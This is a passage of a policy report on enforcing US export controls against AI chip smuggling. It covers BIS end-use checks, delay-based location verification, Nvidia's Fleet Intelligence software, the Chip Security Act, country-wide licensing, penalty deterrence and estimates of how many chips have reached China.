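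The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports there for a post-shipment check in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. BIS fairly objected to a similar comparison in the May audit because most American exports, such as farm products, are harmless or outside its authority. The share of AI server shipments that BIS has checked would be a much better measure, but neither audit gives it.

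More seriously, the auditors found that BIS had lost track of some of its own checks. Of the 642 it approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its system, and 23 of those had never taken place. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million, about as much as five eight-chip servers at the price in the Indonesian deal. The auditors removed the types of goods from the public version at BIS's request, so outsiders can't tell whether any were AI chips.

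Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists hadn't finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to open five preliminary investigations and left 13 sets of Chinese parties off the watch list. Its managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, because the computer system can't send reminders.

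BIS accepted both recommendations in the June audit but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, since end-use checks are only one part of its work. It blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration.

In a 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO found that staff from the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, did some end-use checks without guidance from BIS. GAO saw no assurance that these staff were qualified or impartial. The concern about impartiality is reasonable because their agency's main job is to promote American exports. In another review, GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

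Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, after studying how American chips ended up in Russian weapons. They wrote that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its controls and depended too much on companies to comply voluntarily.

### Visits in China

Under a 2004 arrangement, BIS must ask China's Ministry of Commerce before its Beijing officer can visit a Chinese data center. The ministry schedules the visit and sends its own officials along. It can therefore delay a check for months, and the company knows well in advance that someone is coming.

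In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that exposes Chinese companies to trade restrictions when their government delays end-use checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The number of checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The new policy probably helped, although China also lifted its Covid travel restrictions that year. The number fell to 174 in fiscal 2024.

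These limits matter more for licensed sales, such as the H200 chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers, than for finding smuggled chips. Nobody will ask the Chinese government to arrange a visit to a secret data center, so the useful visit in a smuggling case is to the declared site in Malaysia or Thailand, where the officer can discover that the servers are missing.

### Random and targeted visits

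Suppose American companies have shipped AI servers to 1,000 foreign sites, and the buyers at 20 of them have sent the chips to China. BIS has enough officers for 50 visits a year and picks the sites at random. Each visit has a 2 percent chance of finding a diversion, so the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The exact figure is slightly higher, because BIS wouldn't visit the same site twice. This sounds like a good chance, but the expected number of diversions found is only:

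50 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1

On average, BIS would find one diversion and miss 19. To find half of the 20, it would need to visit 500 sites. The calculation also assumes that officers always notice a diversion. If replicas or false records fool them half the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 39 percent, and BIS would find an average of one every two years.

Now suppose that BIS ranks the sites by red flags, such as a new company or a building without enough power, and that the 100 riskiest sites include 12 of the 20 diversions. If BIS makes all 50 visits within that group, it will almost certainly find at least one diversion and will find six on average, six times as many as the same officers would find without the ranking. This is why it matters that BIS's specialists had no common method for choosing targets.

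But the other eight diversions are among the 900 sites that BIS never visits, and smugglers who learn how the ranking works will try to look like those sites. BIS could instead visit 40 risky sites and 10 chosen at random from the rest. It would find about five diversions instead of six, but no buyer could be sure of avoiding a visit. Ten random visits a year would also give BIS some evidence about whether its ranking works, though it could take many years to collect enough to be useful.

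BIS could also rank sites by the number of chips they hold. The missed checks in China involved goods worth an average of about $76,000 per check, less than the price of two Blackwell chips in the Indonesian deal. One visit to a site that has received $500 million of servers could protect more computing power than thousands of checks on goods of that value.

The timing of checks also matters. In the Super Micro case, many of the servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks. A check a year later could help convict someone, but the chips would already be in use.

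### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification can happen every day without a visit. The usual method uses a "landmark server," a trusted computer at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which shows that the reply came from that chip. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

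No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The time is divided by 2 because the message travels both ways. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

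A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Johor behind a congested network. Officials can therefore use a fast reply to clear a chip, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate further.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so assuming fiber would tighten the limit for the 2-millisecond answer to 200 kilometers. But a smuggler with a fast radio link could break that assumption. The time the chip takes to sign its answer also raises the limit, by 150 kilometers per millisecond if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light.

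Several landmarks can narrow down a chip's location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips close to the border of a restricted country need a more accurate location estimate. For example, Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a chip that answers a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could still be across the border.

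The method depends on the landmarks being secure and the secret key never leaving the chip. Forwarding the message to a chip in China doesn't help a smuggler, because that only adds delay. But someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer in place of the missing chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a person with physical access to a chip might be able to do this. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

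### Trials so far

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) proposed using communication delays to locate AI chips. Developers have since built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Wide use would require manufacturers to update the chips' firmware and someone to set up landmark servers near the main data center hubs.

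In another test, researchers used 169 public network probes to locate a server with Nvidia's B200 chips. The estimated location was within 44 kilometers of the data center where the server was supposed to be, and the test ruled out all 11 decoy sites. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one building in Johor from another. The test also covered only one server, and its operator wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A trial in which a skilled team tries to fake a chip's location would be more informative.

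### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that data center operators could install to monitor their chips. It reports power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are, but it can't change their settings. Nvidia presented it as a tool for keeping data centers running and said its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The Decoder reported that the software could also infer a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services.

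Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. It is free, and anyone can inspect the part of its code that runs on the customer's servers. According to Nvidia, the software also checks each day that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip signs measurements of itself, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values.

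This identity check works only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Operators can still monitor Hopper chips, but the software can't prove which chip is responding. This is a large gap because many of the chips in known smuggling cases were H100s and H200s. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could at least partly close it.

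On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software will let them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia had earlier resisted tracking devices in its products (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

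Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, far fewer than BIS had approved for Chinese companies alone. The requirement also names only neoclouds, so a distributor or telecoms company might not have to install anything, and a smuggler could claim to be one.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a customer who ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to that customer. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites itself. These visits could cover sites that BIS's officers don't have time to visit, but Nvidia has a financial interest in not finding problems at a large customer, so BIS should be able to see the results.

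### Objections to location verification

Some buyers worry that a tracking system could be used to spy on them or switch off their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A location check can work without the ability to disable a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses chips designed to limit their own operation in forbidden places. Such a feature would amount to a kill switch, but Congress can require location checks without requiring it. Buyers may still fear that a later update will add it, although anyone who uses Nvidia's chips already has to trust Nvidia's updates.

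Privacy is also a concern, because data on how busy a company's chips are could be valuable to its competitors or to Nvidia's sales staff. A pure location check needs only the chip's identity, its signed answer and the delay, which is much less than Fleet Intelligence collects. An independent body could run the landmarks and tell BIS only which chips failed the check.

The direct cost seems low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Brass and Aarne estimated a system with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is about the price of three eight-chip servers in the Indonesian deal. The estimate is for the simple software version, and companies would presumably spend much more on staff to handle chips that fail to respond because of a broken cable or a strict firewall. Some secure data centers have no internet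 connection and would need visits instead.

Sellers also worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he called the new compliance measures "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. BIS could encourage adoption by reviewing applications faster when the buyer agrees to location checks.

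The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." "Potentially infeasible" is now hard to defend, since Nvidia is requiring its own customers to use software for the same purpose. "Untested" is still partly true, because nobody has publicly shown that such a system works across millions of chips when smugglers try to defeat it.

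In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that buyers of AI chips will likewise turn to China, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But those chips were sold inside China, where US controls already keep out the best American chips, so the figures don't show that a buyer in Germany or Brazil would choose a weaker chip to avoid a location check.

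### The Chip Security Act

Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security features, and Commerce would recommend ways to make export controls more flexible, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

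The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate later put it in its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In November the Trump administration was discussing the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

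On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the final bill. It will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades.

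Eastland describes the measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The "or" could matter a lot, because an inventory system might be just a list of serial numbers that the operator updates, which a dishonest operator can falsify. If the final text leaves the choice open, the Commerce Department will have to decide whether an inventory must include signed responses from the chips.

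The original wording also applied to chips before export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not have covered chips already abroad unless someone sold or moved them. Even if the law takes effect in 2027, hundreds of thousands of older chips could remain outside the system for years.

### What each method can detect

The table compares a thorough visit with a working location check. It assumes that the officer can see running servers and records, and that nobody has extracted the chips' keys.

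| Problem | End-use check | Location verification |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer moved the servers to China | Yes, if BIS visits the declared site after the move | Usually, because the chips stop answering or answer too slowly |
| The buyer moved them to another building nearby | Yes | Probably not |
| The buyer installed replicas | Yes, if the officer asks to see the servers running | Yes, because a replica can't sign the answer |
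| The servers are in the right place, but the buyer is a front company | Sometimes, from staff, payments and records | No |
| A Chinese company rents the chips through another company | Only if contracts or access logs reveal it | No |

A location check is better than an officer's visit for detecting moved hardware, because it can cover every chip every day, while an officer sees a few sites on a few days. But it can't show who owns or uses a chip. The servers that INF Tech rents in Indonesia, for example, would pass a location check because they are where Indosat said they would be.

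The two methods work best together. Suppose all 1,000 sites in the earlier example install location software, and the location check fails for chips at 100 of them. At 80 of these sites the cause is an ordinary network fault, and at the other 20 the chips have gone to China. If BIS makes its 50 visits to those 100 sites, it finds 10 diversions on average instead of one.

When a site's chips don't answer, BIS could also ask the operator for a live video of the servers before sending anyone, with the inspector choosing which machines to show. This would resolve many of the cases caused by network faults without the cost of a visit, and give officers more time for sites where the chips answer normally but the customer's business doesn't explain why it needs them.

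## Country-wide licenses, penalties and the help of other governments

A well-prepared front company can get past both sellers and inspectors. If officials no longer trust checks on individual buyers in a country, they can require a license for nearly every shipment there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion."

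### The five-country license requirement

Sellers now need a license to send covered chips to any of the five countries, or to transfer them within one. WilmerHale points out that the requirement applies whatever the chips are for. It brings the number of countries subject to such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more.

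BIS reviews applications case by case. According to The National Law Review, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An honest buyer in Jakarta could therefore lose an order because of its government's record. Most license exceptions don't apply, but the one for manufacturing is still available in some circumstances, which should help factories that build servers for customers elsewhere.

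The main exclusion exempts a seller from this license requirement when the customer is American. Either the end user or the ultimate consignee must have its headquarters in the United States, or belong to an ultimate parent that does. In return, the seller must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date.

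This exclusion reverses the headquarters test, because the seller has to show that a company is American. The wording alone seems to cover RiCloud, which is based in San Jose, but the older headquarters test still applies to RiCloud because its parent is Chinese. American operators in Malaysia also remain subject to the remote access control in § 744.24.

Whether the exclusion applies is less clear when a foreign operator buys the servers and an American company rents them. Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, has announced two Malaysian data centers for OpenAI's operations and a deal to rent capacity in the region to Meta. If such an operator is headquartered outside the United States, the exclusion applies only when the American tenant counts as the "end user." BIS should say whether it does, since a lot of American computing in the region could depend on the answer.

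### Who has to prove what

Under the headquarters test, a seller can ship to Indonesia unless it knows that a Chinese company is behind the order. The new requirement means the seller must get a license from BIS before shipping, whether or not it suspects Chinese involvement. In the Indosat deal, for example, Aivres would have had to apply for a license before its 32 racks left California, and BIS could have asked who would use them.

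But the requirement stops a front company only if BIS notices something the seller missed. BIS's approval of New Matrix, with its empty office, suggests BIS sometimes doesn't. A front company can also move to a country that isn't on the list, such as Japan.

Country-wide licensing mostly burdens buyers who are neither American nor working for Chinese companies. A Malaysian hospital that wants one eight-chip server now needs the same permission as a cloud company that wants 10,000 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each customer, equal to 1,699 H100s, would have exempted the hospital, but BIS has deleted it. An exception for, say, 64 H100s a year would exempt most hospitals and universities, although a smuggler with 20 front companies could use it to get 1,280 chips a year. BIS could reduce that risk by requiring sellers to report these small orders too.

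Larger projects are also on hold. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites bankers who said lenders had paused about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. The bankers spoke before BIS had published the rule and expected delays of up to six months.

### Why the AI Diffusion Rule ended

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses almost everywhere and treated three groups of countries differently. Companies in 18 allied countries could have bought as many chips as they liked, unless they had a parent company in a restricted country. Restricted countries would have faced a presumption of denial. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), every other country would have had a default limit of 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. A government could have gotten up to twice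 as much by making security commitments to the United States.

Large cloud companies could apply for a separate approval to build data centers around the world. They would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

Covering so many countries meant that a smuggler turned away in Malaysia couldn't simply try Brazil. The limits would also have held down the number of chips anyone could divert through one country, even if every customer check there failed.

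BIS said in a May 2025 announcement, which appears in its *News and Updates* (2026), that it was dropping the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." BIS did not estimate the harm to innovation or the burden on companies. The damage to relations is easy to see, since the 18 allies did not include Israel, Switzerland or Poland, a NATO member.

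The replacement does not restrict Poland, but it is in some ways stricter for Malaysia and Singapore, which have lost the allowance for small orders. BIS now also makes arrangements with individual governments. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive AI chips without a license. BIS linked this to the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centers. Other governments may conclude that investment matters at least as much as good customs work.

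### Nvidia's halt on shipments

In late November 2026, Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their server orders to ship. The Financial Times reported this, citing three unnamed people, in an article that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia declined to comment. The reports don't mention Brazil, the fifth country now covered by the license requirement.

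The people said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, as Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the rule. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) calls it temporary and cites one unnamed person who said there was a way to release the delayed orders eventually. Neither account gives an end date or the number of servers waiting.

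Nvidia's accounts are of little help in estimating the size of the halt. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Nvidia and Singaporean officials also told Gao and Hawkins that many customers use Singapore only as a billing address (*Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*).

The halt may go further than the law requires, since sellers can still supply American companies if they file the monthly reports. Indian Defense News expects the halt to disrupt some American companies' plans in the region. It isn't clear whether Nvidia is holding back orders that qualify for the exclusion or only orders from foreign operators with American tenants.

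Aolani, one of the companies affected, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. According to CNA, some bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop the deal. If it does, ByteDance will have lost computing power because Nvidia and the banks were cautious, before BIS has refused anyone a license. An executive at another cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply.

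### When a fine is enough

A seller who is tempted to ignore a red flag can compare the profit with the likely penalty. Suppose the profit is 30 percent of the sale's value and the fine is twice the value. If *p* is the chance that the government catches and fines the seller, the fine outweighs the profit on average only when:

2*p* > 0.3, so *p* > 15 percent

If the government also takes away the profit, the break-even chance falls to about 13 percent.

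For a large sale, a penalty of twice the sale's value is a realistic maximum. In February 2026 the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, which BIS called the legal maximum, for illegally shipping $126 million of goods to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

Cadence, which sells chip design software and hardware, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million and forfeit another $45 million to the Justice Department. It had sold $45.3 million of technology to a Chinese military university through an alias and made two other illegal transfers to another company. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei and its affiliates.

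The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be to deter a seller at each of three profit margins. These margins are assumptions, not the companies' actual margins.

| Case | Penalty as a multiple of sales | 10 percent margin | 30 percent margin | 70 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 2.0 | 5 percent | 15 percent | 35 percent |
| Cadence, with forfeitures | 3.1 | 3 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent |
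| Bosch | 0.5 | 20 percent | 60 percent | The fine never outweighs the profit |

Bosch reported its own violation and cooperated, which helps explain why its penalty looks far too small. BIS has to offer a large discount for self-reporting and cooperation, or companies that find a violation will not report it. A seller that plans to hide its sales should expect a penalty closer to the one for Applied Materials.

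None of the three companies was selling AI chips, so these cases show only what BIS is willing to impose. They also took a long time. Applied Materials settled about four years after it shipped the equipment in 2021 and 2022. If a seller discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a fine of twice the sale, paid four years later, is equivalent to about 1.4 times the sale today. At a 30 percent margin, the break-even chance of a fine then rises from 15 to about 22 percent.

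On the other hand, a smuggler who keeps shipping risks exposure each time. If each shipment has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of ten is exposed is 40 percent, and investigators can then fine the company for all ten. Fines may therefore work better against a long-running business than against one large sale.

### Prison, lost export rights and informants

When a company is fined for a violation, the salesperson still keeps the commission. A manager who earns 1 percent on $100 million of servers makes $1 million and may have left the company by the time BIS finds out. Prison is therefore a more direct threat than a company fine to the people who make the decisions. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

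Prosecutors have to prove that the person acted willfully, which is hard if a front company supplied convincing documents. They also have to take the person into custody. In the Super Micro case, one of the three defendants has still not appeared in court.

BIS can also ban a company from dealing in American goods, as it did in April 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. BIS lifted the ban three months later, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A server maker that earns $1 billion a year from Nvidia-based products would lose more from a three-year ban than from most fines.

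The threat of an export ban is less credible against a large American company, because a ban would also hurt its customers and workers. BIS required Applied Materials to conduct audits and certify them each year, but let it keep exporting. A ban also doesn't deter a front company that already plans to close after one deal.

Informants could make penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection. Diverting thousands of servers takes drivers, warehouse workers and accountants, and some of them will notice if the labels change or the machines in the data center are fake. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines.

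In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers were allegedly diverted in a few weeks. A fine of twice the value of those sales would be $1.02 billion, and an informant could receive at least $102 million of it. That should tempt almost anyone, including people who helped with the scheme. But a share of a fine is worth nothing if the front company has no money left, so the government would also need to offer a fixed payment for useful tips and employ people to sort the good tips from the bad.

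### Malaysia's missing import records

American investigators usually need the host government's help to search a warehouse, seize servers or question a company's staff. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for US-made AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. It doesn't require a license to import them, and its data centers have not had to disclose their customers.

The permit rule is hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell that 1,000 chips are missing if nobody recorded their arrival. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani admitted to Parliament on December 1, 2026, that "we do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

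Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed affair shows the same difficulty. On November 12, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law to use if the company bought chips for its own use in data centers. The next day his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs for reexports. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that on November 18 he said he had still seen no documents showing that data center tenants had reexported chips. By November 24 the police were investigating, but no result had been announced.

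Johari wants a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import. Officials could then check whether a site uses enough power to run its chips, as sellers and inspectors already can. The government expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

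Even then, some operators may have little idea who ends up using the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that this may be the case for companies that provide only the building and the power. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore had charged three men with fraud by March 2025. Prosecutors accuse them of misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The deals were worth about $390 million, according to *Lỗ hổng trong chuỗi cung ứng chip tại Đông Nam Á*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Two of the men were the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, which advertised itself as Nvidia's first qualified cloud partner in Southeast Asia. The third is a Chinese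 citizen.

Fraud is a practical charge here because prosecutors can focus on the lie to the supplier without having to prove that the servers reached China. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that he couldn't confirm whether they stayed there. He asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Malaysian officials said that month that they had found no evidence of fraud.

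In November 2026, Singapore's authorities also complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. American investigators may have been protecting their own case, but Singapore would find it hard to seize servers based on evidence it hasn't seen.

Taiwan requires export permits for sensitive technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. It questioned Super Micro employees in July 2026, though that is well short of a conviction. Taiwan has strong reasons of its own to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Checks there are also important because of the route the servers allegedly took in the Super Micro case.

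### Why a host government might help

Malaysia could lose data center customers to a neighboring country if it investigates them too eagerly. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, over a third of all approved investment. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

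The damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole might still be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the American restrictions could lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This assumes a six-month disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. But the losses would fall heavily on a few companies. YTL Power, whose data center business has ties to Megaspeed, lost an eighth of its market value in one week in November.

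The United States has also given host governments reasons to cooperate. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or more license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status under its export rules. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November that his country would comply, and the government has promised to tell data centers not to serve blacklisted companies. Compliance is easy when BIS supplies the names, but finding a front company that isn't on any list takes much more work.

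BIS will soon have most of the information Johari requested. The monthly reports will identify the American buyers of new chips in Malaysia, and the license applications will identify nearly all the others. If BIS gave Malaysian customs the names, quantities and serial numbers, officers could check them against export declarations and the machines at each site. BIS would have to add serial numbers to the monthly reports, and the two governments would need to protect business secrets and keep suspects from seeing the list.

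## Estimating how many chips still get through

Malaysia's trade minister doesn't know who imports AI chips into his country, so he can't know how many have gone on to China. Researchers have tried to estimate the total from court cases, news reports, trade statistics and company accounts. The published figures vary from 56 chips to the equivalent of 9 million, mostly because people count different things.

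### Smuggled, owned and rented chips

A Chinese company can use covered chips that smugglers brought into China, that it owns in a data center abroad, or that it rents from someone else. The estimates in the table come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

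| Covered chips | Rule that the number tests | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | The license requirement for shipments to China, and the checks that should expose front companies | 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 |
| Owned by Chinese companies abroad | The headquarters test | No separate estimate |
| Rented by Chinese companies abroad | The November 2026 rule on remote access, and BIS's 50 percent reading | About 1.03 million H100 equivalents, including some that the companies own |

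An H100 equivalent is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

ChinaTalk's figure for remote use combines clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves with computing power they rent. Its biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to both ByteDance and Oracle. If ByteDance owns the servers, every shipment there should have needed a license under the headquarters test. If Oracle owns them and ByteDance rents, most lawyers would have said until November 2026 that no license was necessary. Separate figures for owned and rented computing power would be the most useful evidence on the headquarters test. Without them, we can't tell whether it stopped Chinese companies from getting chips abroad or just led them to rent.

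Smuggling figures don't help much with this either, because a front company such as Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, may have no Chinese parent.

Adding a smuggling estimate to a rental estimate could also count the same chips twice. Someone who thinks Megaspeed sent its missing chips to China would count them as smuggled, while someone who thinks they are still in Malaysia serving Alibaba would count them as rented.

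Rental is the least certain category. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. It starts with the roughly 16 million that large American cloud companies own and subtracts what American AI labs rent. The upper end is therefore closer to what Chinese companies could conceivably rent than to what they have been seen using. The lower end happens to be almost the same as Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, so the two are easy to confuse.

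### Three estimates of smuggling

The best-known early estimate comes from a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which models two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying chips in bulk and reexporting some of them.

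Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one buys. The researchers gave each unknown a range of plausible values and used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws from those ranges many times and calculates a total each time. The spread of the totals can show how uncertain the estimate is, but the method doesn't correct errors in the ranges.

As a rough check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of separate cards about 400, which implies around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same servers, or servers they didn't have but could order.

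ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Its median estimate rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents, after the Super Micro charges became public. Another indictment might raise it by a similar amount.

Epoch AI used two methods, one based on diversion and one on resale, to estimate the quantity of AI chips smuggled into China. For the first, it totaled the alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells, and assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the resale method about 700,000.

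| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | How many front companies exist and how much they buy |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | That the CNAS figure for 2024 is about right |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | What share of smuggling anyone has detected |

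These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI averaged random draws from its two methods, which made the combined range narrower than the range from either one. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods depend heavily on reporting by a few newspapers and include several of the same deals.

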